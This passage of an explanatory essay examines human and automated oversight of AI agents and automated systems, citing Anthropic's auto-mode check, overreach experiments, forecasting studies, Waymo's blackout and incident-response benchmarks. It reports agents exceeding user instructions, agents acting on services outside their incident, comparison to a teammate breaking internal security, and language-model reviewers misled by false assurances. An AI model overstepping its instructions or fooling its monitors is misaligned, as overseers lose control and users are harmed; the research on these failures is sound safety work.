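Requiring commands to pass both the check and the person would have blocked 943 of them, or 89.6%. That rate is 0.6 percentage points higher than with the check alone and 76 points higher than with the person alone.

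A second reviewer is most useful when it makes different mistakes from the first. If the testers' errors had been independent of the check's, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that the check allowed. They caught six, so the commands that the check missed seem to have been harder for people to catch too.

### How far the result reaches

Anthropic sells Claude Code and ran the study while it was deciding whether to make auto mode the default. The testers had no code of their own to lose, which probably made them less careful than they would be at work. But they knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, and that may have made them more careful. Fatigue may not fully explain the decline over a session. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the 17% and 5% figures come from different people, and those who had answered 50 requests may have been clicking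 quickly from the start.

The check's 89% figure also applies only to clearly dangerous commands. In an earlier test on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions, the check missed 17%. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as approved by the user. The check also wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions.

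Other experiments have found much higher catch rates for people. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. People who had to approve or block each action individually blocked 59.6% of the overreaching actions and allowed 94.1% of the actions the task required.

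That is more than four times the catch rate of Anthropic's testers. Yan's participants read plain-language descriptions and made only 18 decisions, more than a third of them about actions they had reason to refuse. Any of these differences could explain the gap, but neither experiment tested them separately.

Programmers fell between the two. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers a coding agent that sometimes wrote code with a flaw that the supplied tests did not detect. The researchers warned them in the instructions that the tests covered only basic functions. The programmers found and fixed the flaw in 28 of 71 tasks (39%). Their success rate ranged from 8% on the hardest task to 75% on the easiest. Advanced programmers did better than beginners, but experience with AI agents made no difference.

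In 79% of the cases where these programmers missed a flaw, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. A team therefore learns very little by asking reviewers whether they are sure.

Anthropic tested only the approval of single commands. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval but only 3% of single actions. People seem to engage more with plans, perhaps because plans come less often and describe the work in words. But the 39% doesn't measure how often users catch errors, because a user may reject a safe plan to get a different design. *Waypoint* (2026) reports that engineers using another coding tool, HULA, approved 82% of plans. It also cites research in which reviewing a plausible plan increased misplaced trust, and points out that a list of steps doesn't show which steps are based on guesses.

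*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticises the field for relying on artificial tasks and indirect measures. All three of these experiments used artificial tasks, so although they are good evidence that approval can fail badly, they only weakly indicate how often it fails in any particular company.

Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that a company's customers depend on. Even with a catch rate of 13.6%, review makes sense for these changes because a mistake could do serious harm.

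### What a review is worth

The expected value of reviewing one action is

V = qcH − (1 − q)vB − r

where q is the share of actions that are harmful, c the catch rate, H the harm that a harmful action does, v the share of good actions that the reviewer wrongly vetoes, B the benefit lost with each wrong veto, and r the cost of a review. The first term is the harm that the review prevents. The other two are what it costs in lost work and in the reviewer's time.

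Suppose that one action in 1,000 is harmful, a harmful action costs $10,000, the reviewer never vetoes a good action and a review costs $0.50. The net value of a review is then V = $10c − $0.50, where c is the share of harmful actions the reviewer catches, so review breaks even at a catch rate of 5%. Anthropic's testers had a catch rate of 17% early in a session, which would make each review worth $1.20, but their rate had fallen to about 5% after 50 requests. A company could therefore gain from review in the first hour of a reviewer's shift but no longer gain from it by the last hour.

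Wrong vetoes raise the catch rate that review needs to break even. Yan's participants blocked 5.9% of the required actions. If the company's reviewers blocked the same share and each wrong veto cost $5, the break-even catch rate would be about 8%.

Human review is worth much less after an automated check, because the check leaves few harmful actions to catch. With the figures from Anthropic's experiment, human review of every action the check allowed would cost 50 cents per action and prevent about 6 cents of harm. The review would pay for itself only if a harmful action cost more than about $88,000. Deleting a customer database could cost that much, but a mistake in a test file could not. This supports Anthropic's advice to save personal review for high-stakes changes.

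A quick glance is a poor way to review such a change, though. Suppose one in 1,000 changes that pass the check is still harmful and would cost the company $100,000. If an engineer spends ten minutes reviewing each change, at a cost of $15, and catches half of the harmful ones, each review prevents an average loss of $50, for a net gain of $35.

The catch rate can also change the decision about whether to ask a person. In the example of the critical server, asking cost $550 per alert, compared with $1,800 for leaving the server alone, but the $550 assumed a reviewer who made no mistakes. Each false alarm that the reviewer wrongly confirms cuts off the server and costs $50,000. If the reviewer confirms 2.7% of false alarms, asking costs as much as leaving the server alone. If the reviewer followed wrong advice 65% of the time, as Skitka's students did, asking would cost about $30,000 per alert.

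### When people change the output

A reviewer who can edit a response may improve it or make it worse. Supply chains provide unusually good evidence on this because software forecasts demand for each product, planners change the forecast, and actual sales later show which forecast was closer.

Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, studied more than 60,000 forecasts at four companies based in Britain. At the average company, planners had changed 75% of the forecasts. At three of the companies, their changes reduced the average percentage error by 3.6 points. Large changes tended to help, probably because planners needed a good reason to risk one. Small changes mostly wasted time. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009), a fuller analysis of the data, found that small changes often made the forecast worse.

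Planners were also too optimistic. More than a third of their upward changes at the three companies were in the wrong direction. If the companies had kept only the downward changes, the error would have fallen by more than 20 points instead of 3.6. At the fourth company, a retailer, upward changes raised the error from 32% to 65%. But its planners were often estimating the stock needed to prevent a shortage rather than the most likely sales, so the comparison was unfair to them.

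A larger dataset also showed a modest benefit. Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025), in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, analysed about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that planners' changes typically improved accuracy and reduced bias for just over half of the products. They found little evidence that planners made good use of information the algorithm lacked.

The best reason to change an automated response is having information that the system lacks. For example, an analyst who knows that the sales team is at a conference in Lisbon should stop the playbook from locking their accounts. Lowering a threshold from 0.90 to 0.88 because the week felt busy is probably a waste of time. Fildes and Goodwin recommend recording a reason for every change. In their survey, 69% of companies claimed to do this, but none of the four companies they observed collected the reasons effectively.

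Letting people edit the output can still be worthwhile if they would otherwise refuse to use the system. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect forecasting algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, and that the size of the changes allowed mattered little. A designer may therefore be able to win people over by allowing only small adjustments, which can't do much damage.

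Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments in a 2024 meta-analysis, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to beat people alone on tasks where people outperformed the AI, but to do worse than the AI alone where the AI outperformed people. A likely explanation is that people who are worse than the AI at a task are also bad at telling when to overrule it. The average covers very different tasks and systems, so a team still has to test its own reviewers with its own system.

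A company can also combine a planner's judgement with the software's forecast without giving the planner the final word. Nigel Harvey recommends averaging the two forecasts in Foresight's *When and How Should Statistical Forecasts be Judgmentally Adjusted?* The 2025 analysis found that a statistical correction for planners' known biases improved the forecasts they had changed. *A Planner-centric Approach to Judgmental Forecasting* (van Hove, 2024) reports newer research in which a method of integrating human judgement with the algorithm beat direct adjustment in the laboratory and usually in the field. Averaging works for quantities such as next month's orders, but not for yes-or-no actions such as deleting a database.

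### Which remedies work

Telling people to be careful does very little. Skitka tested several remedies in a second experiment, with 144 students doing the same flying task. The table compares the results with those from the newer experiments on AI agents.

| Remedy | Experiment | Measured result |
|---|---|---|
| Teach people about automation bias | Skitka | They followed 2.59 of 6 wrong instructions, against 3.84 with ordinary training, but missed as many unannounced events |
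| Show the word "Verify" with each instruction | Skitka | No effect on either error |
| Add a second person | Skitka | No effect on either error |
| Let people set standing rules, so that the agent asks less often | Yan | Requests fell from 18 to 10.9, and the catch rate fell from 59.6% to 39.6% |
| Let an AI model choose which actions need approval | Yan | Requests fell from 18 to 10, and the catch rate was 53.9% |
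| Show people the results of their earlier work | Dissanayake and colleagues | The catch rate rose from 28% to 51%, with no control group |

Adding a second reviewer may not be a reliable safeguard, because each person may rely on the other. In research on hiring decisions that BrainFacts describes, reminding people of their responsibility didn't help.

**Fewer and larger decisions.** Yan's results show that asking people less often isn't enough. Participants could set each type of action to "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When the agent then asked, they approved 67% of the actions that went beyond the task, compared with 40% among people who were asked to approve every action. Setting the rules may have made them feel they had already dealt with the danger. The comparison is not fully randomized, because Yan later recruited extra people only for the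 group with rules.

The AI model in Yan's experiment flagged all seven harmful actions and passed them to a person, who approved 46% of them. Blocking everything the model flagged would have stopped all seven, but also three of the 11 required actions. If a team uses a check to reduce the number of approval requests, it should let the check block the clearest cases and ask people only about those where they have information that the check lacks.

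Asking people to review larger decisions looks more promising, although the evidence is indirect. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most of the 15 agent systems it examined ask about single commands. A few ask about a whole plan, and the coding agent Devin asks once about the plan and again about the finished code. A reviewer with an hour has 30 seconds for each of 120 requests, but would have ten minutes for each of six plans. No experiment here measures how many harmful plans people catch, so a team that makes this change should test it.

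**Judging before seeing the advice.** People are more likely to agree with an AI system if they see its decision before forming their own (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*). *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) cites research in which people relied less on wrong advice when they had to decide first. An analyst could look at the login, the travel bookings and the list of copied files, and record a verdict before seeing the software's.

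When reviewers estimate quantities, it may be better for them to see the statistical forecast first. Harvey advises adjusting a statistical forecast rather than making one's own and then revising it to take account of the statistics. Judging first also takes longer, because reviewers have to work through the evidence themselves, so it suits a few important decisions better than hundreds of minor ones.

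**Seeded errors.** A team can insert fake harmful requests among the real ones, as Anthropic did, and tell the reviewer immediately afterwards whether they caught each one. This is the only remedy here that also measures the catch rate. If one action in 1,000 is harmful and an analyst reviews 100 a day, they will see a harmful action about every ten days and need 500 days to collect 50 cases. Adding two fakes a day would provide 50 cases in 25 days. A catch rate of 50% measured on 50 cases has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

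It is less certain that seeding also makes reviewers more careful. The improvement Dissanayake and colleagues saw after feedback could have come partly from practice. Their programmers caught 12 of 24 hidden flaws in tasks that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, but if vigilance fades that quickly, an annual test will not maintain it.

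A small improvement in the catch rate is enough for seeding to pay for itself. With the costs in the earlier example, raising the catch rate by five percentage points is worth $0.50 per action, or $50 a day for an analyst who reviews 100 actions, while reviewing two fakes costs $1. The fakes have to resemble the harm the team fears, and approving one must never run anything. Staff should know that the team uses fakes. If they refuse a real attack because they think it's a test, they have still made the right decision.

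### Automated reviewers can trust too much as well

An AI reviewer doesn't get tired, but it can accept a tool's output as uncritically as Skitka's students did. Liu and Gao asked language models to find security flaws in computer code and gave them notes from a code analysis program, some of which were false. False assurances that the code contained a necessary safeguard reduced the detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points. False warnings that a safeguard was missing never significantly reduced accuracy, because the models looked for the safeguard and often found it.

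Telling the models to treat assurances as unproven claims seemed to work at first, but the improvement disappeared when Liu and Gao repeated the test on new code. Having a model check each note in a separate step, then showing it which notes were wrong, raised one model's accuracy by 12 points when it was given false assurances. A second model gained about half as much, which could have been due to chance.

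Anthropic deals with a similar risk by giving its check only the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. It leaves out the agent's explanations and the output of its tools so that the agent can't persuade the check to approve an action. Including that material made the check worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's request. Without it, however, the check can't determine whether the agent looked up or made up the name of a job it proposes to delete.

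A team that uses an AI reviewer should test it with false assurances as well as dangerous commands. For example, the team could attach an "identity verified" note to a simulated login from a stolen account and check whether the reviewer still examines the evidence.

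## Choosing what the system does while it waits for a person

A system that refers a decision to a person needs a fallback action, which is what it does until the person answers. The analyst may be asleep when the software flags the three o'clock login. If the designer hasn't chosen a fallback, the account stays open, and a thief could keep copying. Locking the account would prevent that, but it could also cut off the sales director.

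Stopping is not always safe for a machine that moves. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, and a stopped car that is harmless at the kerb would be in great danger on a railway crossing. The length of the stop matters too. A car that stops at a junction for ten seconds annoys the driver behind it, but if it stays for 40 minutes it can hold up an ambulance.

California's rules for driverless cars don't settle where a car may stop. The state Department of Motor Vehicles' *Order to Adopt Title 13, Division 1, Chapter 1 Article 3.7* defines a "minimal risk condition" as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip can't continue. A car standing in the middle of a junction could arguably meet that definition. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith writes that he has pushed for four years to add a minimum standard to the engineering definition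 of the term. He argues that a car that pauses in a traffic lane, where a human driver would not, may not deserve to be classed as able to manage without a person.

### The San Francisco blackout

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several US cities. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a San Francisco electricity substation caused a power cut that began at 1:09 p.m., peaked about two hours later and affected about 130,000 customers (Smart Cities Dive, 2025). Many traffic lights went dark.

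Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns. Sometimes, however, a car asked a remote assistant to confirm that it could cross, and waited at the junction until one answered. Remote assistants advise the car over a data link but don't steer it. Waymo says in *Autonomously navigating the real world* that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in requests created a backlog and some cars waited too long.

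Waymo (2026) gave the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates driverless passenger services, a fuller account in January. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area. They had no notable trouble in the first few hours, but at about 5 p.m. the requests rose far above the usual number and answers slowed. At 5:55 p.m. Waymo suspended the service and sped up its efforts to park the cars or return them to depots. In the filing, Waymo doesn't explain why the surge came two hours after the power cut peaked.

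The cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, and after over 96% of them they eventually drove on by themselves. Waymo says the total includes stops for congestion and other drivers' behaviour. Even if every stop had been at a dark signal, there would have been fewer than one long stop for every four signals crossed. The county's transportation authority, SFCTA, seems to confuse stops with cars when it reports more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. It also reports that people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times.

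*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents with driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. One stopped Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, another fully blocked a street near an active fire, and a third held up a bus or tram for 41 minutes. The agency thinks these figures are too low because its staff had more urgent work than filling in reports. It also admits that it can't fully separate the effect of the cars from that of the power cut.

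Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's special hotline 31 times, for a total of two hours and 36 minutes, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The power cut had therefore overloaded both the staff who answered the cars' requests for help and the hotline for reporting cars in the way. Most reports of blocked streets came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended the service, which stopped new rides but couldn't move cars that were already stuck.

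### What the critics said and what Waymo changed

Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. The two are hard to separate, because the software made the cars send requests and wait, and the company had too few people to answer them. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wanted the federal government to require backup remote staff for catastrophic failures. She and Koopman both thought that companies should meet extra permit conditions once their fleets exceed a certain size, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*.

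Smith suspected that Waymo had managed the requests badly. If a company sorts and assigns requests poorly, he wrote, delays can grow far longer than the staff shortage alone would cause. He also noticed some Waymo cars blocking others in pictures of the jams, so staff might have had to free them in a particular order. Smith called this speculation. Waymo has since told city supervisors that it created a triage system, which fits his suspicion but doesn't confirm it.

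Waymo called the blackout a unique challenge, while Koopman called the failure "entirely foreseeable". Power cuts are foreseeable, and Waymo's own explanation supports Koopman. The company introduced the confirmation requests when it had few cars, and these requests worked in smaller outages. Waymo said it was now refining them to match its current scale.

Waymo has added an internal alert that warns staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, and staff can now mark a region as blacked out so that cars there need to ask less often. The company says it has also given its hotline staff more training. At a hearing in March 2026, it apologised but declined to say how many remote assistants it had for each car, or how long its stopped cars had blocked traffic.

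### How a queue can stop a fleet

These numbers are invented and do not describe Waymo. A company has 1,000 cars on the road, and its staff can answer 300 requests an hour. On a normal day, each car asks for help once every ten driving hours. That makes 100 requests an hour, so the staff are busy a third of the time.

During a blackout each car asks once every half hour of driving, and waits until somebody answers:

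1. If all 1,000 cars were moving, they would send 2,000 requests an hour. The staff can answer only 300, so a queue forms.
2. A waiting car sends no new requests. As more cars wait, fewer new requests arrive.
3. The queue stops growing when the moving cars send exactly as many requests as the staff can answer. Each moving car sends two an hour, so this happens when 150 cars are moving.
4. The other 850 cars, or 85% of the fleet, stand waiting. At 300 answers an hour, a car that joins the queue waits 850/300 hours, or about two hours and 50 minutes.

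In general, if N cars each send k requests per driving hour and the staff can answer m an hour, the share of the fleet left waiting is

1 − m/(kN)

whenever kN is greater than m. The queue also grows quickly. About 540 cars would be waiting after half an hour and about 735 after an hour, so a manager who took an hour to notice would find most of the fleet already stopped. If power then returned and the staff still had to answer every old request, a full queue would take about three and a half hours to clear. Cars should therefore be able to withdraw a question once the lights come back on.

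With only 100 cars, the same blackout would produce at most 200 requests an hour, and the same staff could handle them. A company could test this fallback in several real blackouts, find that it worked, and then add more cars than its staff could handle in the next one.

Averages hide the danger because they don't show whether requests arrive together. On normal days the requests are mostly unrelated, since one car might need help with a parked lorry and another with a puddle. By chance alone, the staff would get more than 150 requests in an hour about once in 90 years. In a blackout, every car needs help with the same problem at the same time. Ten hours of blackout a year, even at 2,000 requests an hour, would raise the yearly average only from 100 an hour to about 102. A manager looking at that average would conclude that the company had three times as many staff as it needed.

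### Five remedies

The table applies five remedies to the invented fleet during the blackout.

| Remedy | Effect | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Double the staff | 70% of the cars wait instead of 85% | Money, since the staff would be busy only a sixth of the time on normal days |
| Let each car ask only once in four driving hours | 250 requests an hour, so the staff keep up | A human check on seven of every eight uncertain crossings |
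| Make one decision for the whole fleet | Requests about dark signals nearly disappear | Separate judgement, so one mistake affects every car |
| Answer the most dangerous cases first | Urgent requests get an answer in under a minute, but 85% of the cars still wait | Time for everyone else |
| Change the fallback after two minutes | At most about 6% of the cars wait at once | A human answer to more than four in five requests |

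**Hiring more staff** could prevent a queue, but the company would need to answer 2,000 requests an hour, which would take nearly seven times as many people. They would be idle 95% of the time on normal days. The Assembly Committee on Transportation's *SB 1246* (2026), an analysis for California's legislature, put Waymo's staff at about 70 remote assistants on duty for 3,000 cars. That is one for every 43 cars, though it was unclear how many cars were on the road at once. The analysis cites a study in which one person could best supervise five to seven vehicles and manage nine in a surge. But people in that study watched the vehicles continuously, which is a different job from answering occasional questions.

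Versions of the bill would have required one remote worker for every five or every three cars. Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* objected that a fixed ratio ignores how often cars need help. The queue supports this objection, because a thousand cars need 100 answers an hour on one day and 2,000 on another. The same variation means a company can't use its normal request rate to justify a small staff.

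Having the cars send fewer requests works only if they usually make the right decision without help. A company can check this on normal days by having each car record, before the assistant's answer arrives, what it would have done. If the assistant almost always agrees with the car, the requests add little. The company should examine the few disagreements especially closely, because an unnecessary question takes only a few seconds, while a wrong decision to cross could kill somebody.

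A person who confirms that a district has no power can answer hundreds of identical requests from a fleet at once. Waymo's new region marking appears to work this way. But the answer may be wrong for particular junctions. During the San Francisco blackout, police directed traffic by hand at some junctions, and a car that treated these as four-way stops could have driven against an officer's signal. The answer should therefore cover a small area and expire, and a car should still send a new request when it detects something the person didn't anticipate.

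If the queue is ordered by danger, an urgent request won't wait long, because the staff in the example finish a request every 12 seconds on average. But the company has to know which requests are urgent. A car may not detect that it is blocking an ambulance three vehicles back, so a dispatcher's call should move that car's request to the front of the queue. If another Waymo is blocking the car, staff have to move that Waymo first.

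With a time limit, the car would stop waiting after a set period without an answer. It could then cross slowly when the junction looks clear, or turn off the road and park. Crossing means acting in the situation where the software was unsure, and turning off may be impossible in a traffic jam.

Suppose an assistant would overrule the car's choice once in 1,000 requests, a wrong crossing costs $50,000 on average, and a blocked junction costs other road users $20 a minute. Crossing without an answer then has an expected cost of $50, the same as waiting two and a half minutes. If an answer is likely to take 20 seconds, the car should wait. If the wait is likely to be nearly three hours, the car should cross as soon as the way looks clear, without waiting two and a half minutes first. The company should therefore send each car an estimate of the waiting time, and keep a fixed limit on waiting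 for when the car has no connection.

A decision for the whole fleet is the best of these remedies for a blackout, because it removes the shared cause of the requests. Priority for emergency vehicles has few drawbacks and should accompany it. But a fleet-wide decision requires somebody to recognise the shared cause, so the cars also need a time limit on waiting in case nobody does.

Campbell (2026), in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, reported that Waymo paused its San Francisco service again in November 2026 after several cars could not get through flooded streets and caused jams. An alert that counted cars standing still in one district would detect both floods and dark signals, unlike one that counts only questions about dark signals. The right fallback would still differ, since driving slowly through a dark junction is often reasonable but driving into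 water of unknown depth is not.

### When pulling over did the harm

A car that pulls over instead of waiting where it stopped can also do serious harm. On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian, who landed in the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a General Motors company. The Cruise car stopped, but then tried to pull over and dragged the pedestrian 20 feet, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

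Pulling over after a minor collision gets the car out of traffic, but it is dangerous when someone is under the car. The software chose this fallback because it had misclassified the collision. Staying still would have prevented the dragging without requiring a correct classification.

Dragging a person is so much worse than blocking a lane that a car should need very strong evidence that nobody is underneath before it moves. If dragging a person is 1,000 times as bad as blocking a lane until help arrives, the car should move only if the chance that somebody is underneath is below about 0.1%. A company could require a car to stay still after any contact with a person until a remote assistant has looked through its cameras. Some cars would then block traffic after harmless bumps, and if the cameras can't show the space under the car, somebody would have to come and look.

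A time limit that makes sense at a dark junction would be dangerous when the car has just hit someone. In that case, if nobody answers after two minutes, the car should keep still and call the emergency services. The fallback has to depend on why the car stopped. Where the software can't determine the reason, the designer has to compare the worst outcome of moving with the worst outcome of staying.

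California's DMV took away Cruise's permit after claims that the company had misrepresented the crash by pausing its video before the dragging. Cruise never regained permission to operate without a human driver.

### Directions from outside the company

In San Francisco, the city workers who most needed the cars moved had to ask Waymo to move them. California has since given these workers the power to issue an "emergency geofencing message", which orders a company to keep its driverless cars out of an area because of an emergency. The legislature created this power in 2024, and it took effect on 1 July 2026 as part of section 38751 of the state's Vehicle Code.

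The section, as reproduced by FindLaw (2025), lets police officers, firefighters, dispatchers and other emergency officials send a company a message ordering its fleet to leave or avoid an area. They can identify the area by address, junction, coordinates or any other customary means. They must say how long the order will initially last, and can extend it if necessary. The company must direct its fleet to comply within two minutes of receiving the message. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) adds that cars already inside the area must leave and that a company's permit may be restricted or suspended for violations.

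This control is well designed in several ways. The official doesn't need to know what each car is doing or why it stopped. The order covers a defined area and has an end time, and the company can't decline it just because it assesses the situation differently. The official is also likely to know about the fire or gas leak before the cars detect it.

However, the two minutes are the limit for sending the instruction, and the section sets no deadline for the cars to leave. A car that is waiting for an assistant or stuck behind another car may receive the instruction and stay where it is, so an order to leave is useful only if the car has a fallback that lets it move. Something similar happened during the blackout, when San Francisco was already sending companies voluntary "avoid the area" messages. The city sent two about the fire near Grant Avenue, at 5:32 and 5:37 p.m., but a Waymo blocked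 one of the fire crews anyway, and a dispatcher who had called about it was still on hold at 5:53.

The section therefore also requires direct ways to reach a person. The company must answer its emergency line within 30 seconds whenever its cars are on the road, and the person who answers must be able to stop a car, move it as an official directs or let the official move it. Calls during the blackout lasted five minutes on average. If a car has controls inside, police and firefighters must have access to them. Companies also need a way to verify that a message is genuine, because someone could forge one to clear a district of driverless cars or send them all into a neighboring district.

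The section had its first big test three days after it took effect, when more than 100,000 people came to San Francisco for the 4 July fireworks and Waymo cars contributed to severe gridlock. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) quotes a letter in which Mayor Daniel Lurie told the state that the manual overrides for public safety staff reportedly "did not work as designed". The letter doesn't establish what went wrong. Waymo replied that it had successfully supported some of the city's biggest events and was working with officials on the lessons from this one. Some residents wanted the cars banned from such events, but Smith told the station that a ban could only be a short-term answer, since people such as hospital staff still need to get to work.

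The state tightened the law again in September. The new version of section 38751, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026), replaces the current one on 1 July 2028. Companies will need enough communications capacity for the largest number of simultaneous remote sessions they expect, and enough staff to respond immediately to every request. The official digest, on CalMatters' *SB 1246* (2026), lists no fixed ratio of staff to cars. In an emergency that affects a whole fleet, a company will have to tell local dispatchers the location and condition of its cars, and send technicians to any it can't recover remotely. City attorneys will be able to sue for civil penalties.

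Taken literally, the law would require the hypothetical company to employ enough people to answer 2,000 requests an hour immediately. The company could comply more cheaply by making the cars ask less often, so the law may reduce human checks as well as delays. Whether that is an improvement depends on how often the checks catch a mistake.

The duty to respond immediately does not apply when a wider telecommunications failure cuts off the car's mobile connection. This exception is reasonable because no company could answer a car it can't reach. But an earthquake could easily cause such a failure while also starting fires, blocking roads and knocking out traffic signals. The cars could then receive neither advice from the company nor an order from the fire department, and would have only the fallback stored on board.

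## Letting an AI agent revise its own response

Schneier's 2017 essay asked for a response system that could change during an incident, which an AI agent can do. If it restarts a server and the errors continue, it can read the logs again, form another theory and try a different repair, but nobody can review that repair in advance.

### Agents as first responders

Software companies keep an engineer on call to answer alerts at any hour. In *On-Call Is Now Theatre* (August 2026), Boris Tane proposed giving that job to AI agents. He argued that companies set their alert thresholds high to avoid waking engineers unnecessarily. Agents' attention is less scarce, so they could look into thousands of weak signals, such as a queue slightly longer than usual for a Tuesday. They would close false alarms, fix what they could, and call a person only for "something genuinely novel", with the evidence already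 assembled. Many fixes would arrive as pull requests, which are proposed code changes that an engineer accepts or rejects. Tane is building a product, Polylane, on this idea.

Investigating weak signals is much safer than acting on them. If an agent investigated 1,000 harmless signals a day and wrongly decided to repair 1% of them, it would make ten needless changes a day. Submitting the changes as pull requests would let an engineer catch them, but only if she read them carefully, and people often approve pull requests without doing so.

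Lorin Hochstein replied the next day on his blog, Surfing Complexity, in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (2026). He expects some teams to adopt Tane's proposal and thinks agents will fix many incidents. But to do that, agents need permission to act without human involvement, and one day they will meet a fault they can't handle. Tane assumes the agent will then call an engineer. Hochstein fears it will attempt a repair that makes the fault worse, and that people will get involved only after several failed attempts. They would then have to work out what the software and the agents had done together, possibly while "fighting the agents", which would still be attempting repairs.

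Hochstein also thinks agents behave less predictably than colleagues do. He cites a talk by OpenAI staff about security incidents at OpenAI and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. He compares the agents to a teammate who uses unknown software flaws to break through internal security and get the job done. He doesn't expect better models to be easier to predict.

### Ashby's law

Hochstein uses a principle from cybernetics, the study of control systems, to explain both the promise and the danger of agents. The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, who published the principle in the 1950s, used "variety" to mean the number of different states a system can be in. Under Ashby's law, a controller needs enough variety to match that of the problems it has to control.

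If each response fixed only one kind of fault, a playbook with six responses could fix only six out of 60 kinds. In real systems, one response can fix many kinds of fault, as restarting a server does, but a short list of responses still leaves some faults unfixed. An agent can combine actions in far more ways, so it could in principle handle a much wider range of faults.

The agent's own complexity then becomes a problem for the people who have to take over. If the software can fail in 60 ways and the agent can leave it in any of 20 conditions, an engineer may face up to 1,200 combinations without enough variety in her own responses to handle them.

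A stop control helps because the engineer can use it without understanding the agent. One command puts the agent in a single known state, whatever it was doing. But she still needs to know which of the 20 conditions the agent left the software in.

### How well agents diagnose and repair faults

*SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 90 faults in running cloud applications. Each agent tried every problem three times and had to explain the cause of the fault, then repair it. The table shows the results for runs with no unrelated disturbances added.

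| Agent and model | Right diagnosis | Successful repair | Both | Repair after right diagnosis | Repair after wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6% | 75.6% | 60.7% | 84% | 54% |
| Stratus, Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5% | 78.5% | 54.8% | 89% | 62% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 70.0% | 63.7% | 53.3% | 76% | 35% |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% | 40.4% | 27.4% | 68% | 22% |

Agents often repaired faults they had misdiagnosed. Sometimes they recognised a familiar symptom and applied the usual remedy, and sometimes they noticed the fault persisted and changed their diagnosis. Stratus, which can undo a failed repair before trying another, had the highest repair rate. With Sonnet 4.6, it averaged 1.88 repair attempts after a correct diagnosis and 3.82 after a wrong one. The table also implies that, for every agent, more than half of failed repairs followed a wrong diagnosis. Repeated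 failure is therefore a useful sign that the agent has misdiagnosed the fault.

The results are less encouraging for Tane's plan to have agents call a person when a problem is new. On 13 problems of kinds that earlier benchmarks lacked, the share that Claude Code both diagnosed and repaired fell to 28%, and Codex's share was 15%. In one, the researchers made a disk return occasional errors. Stratus and Claude Code attributed the fault to the application every time, and neither proposed checking the disk. Clark and colleagues found that agents generally pursued the first plausible anomaly they met. An agent that does this may not recognise that a problem is new, and so would not call anyone. SREGym didn't test this directly because its tools did not include a way to call a person.

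Agents did far worse when faults overlapped. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) introduced about 60 faults in an hour, with around six active at a time, and ran each agent every two minutes. The best system scored 41.3 out of 100, and a fixed set of rules with no language model came second overall. No system repaired more than 2.4% of the faults before the researchers removed them, usually four to twelve minutes after each fault began.

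In six of the 18 combinations of agent and model, users had more failed or slow requests than when nobody intervened. The worst combination increased them by half. This is the first part of what Hochstein fears, although the fixed rules also made the service worse, by 11%. One agent took up to 35% of its actions on services outside the incident it was meant to repair.

Tian and colleagues tested agents under harsher conditions than those in most companies, using cheap models, spending less than $8 on each run, and giving the agents 110 seconds at a time. Companies have also released stronger models since Clark and colleagues ran their tests, so the best current agents probably do better than either benchmark suggests. Agents seem to be getting steadily better at diagnosis. Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA* (2026) tests them on records of past incidents, without asking them to repair anything.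 The top score was 47% when it launched in May and is now 56.2%.

### Diagnosis without permission to act

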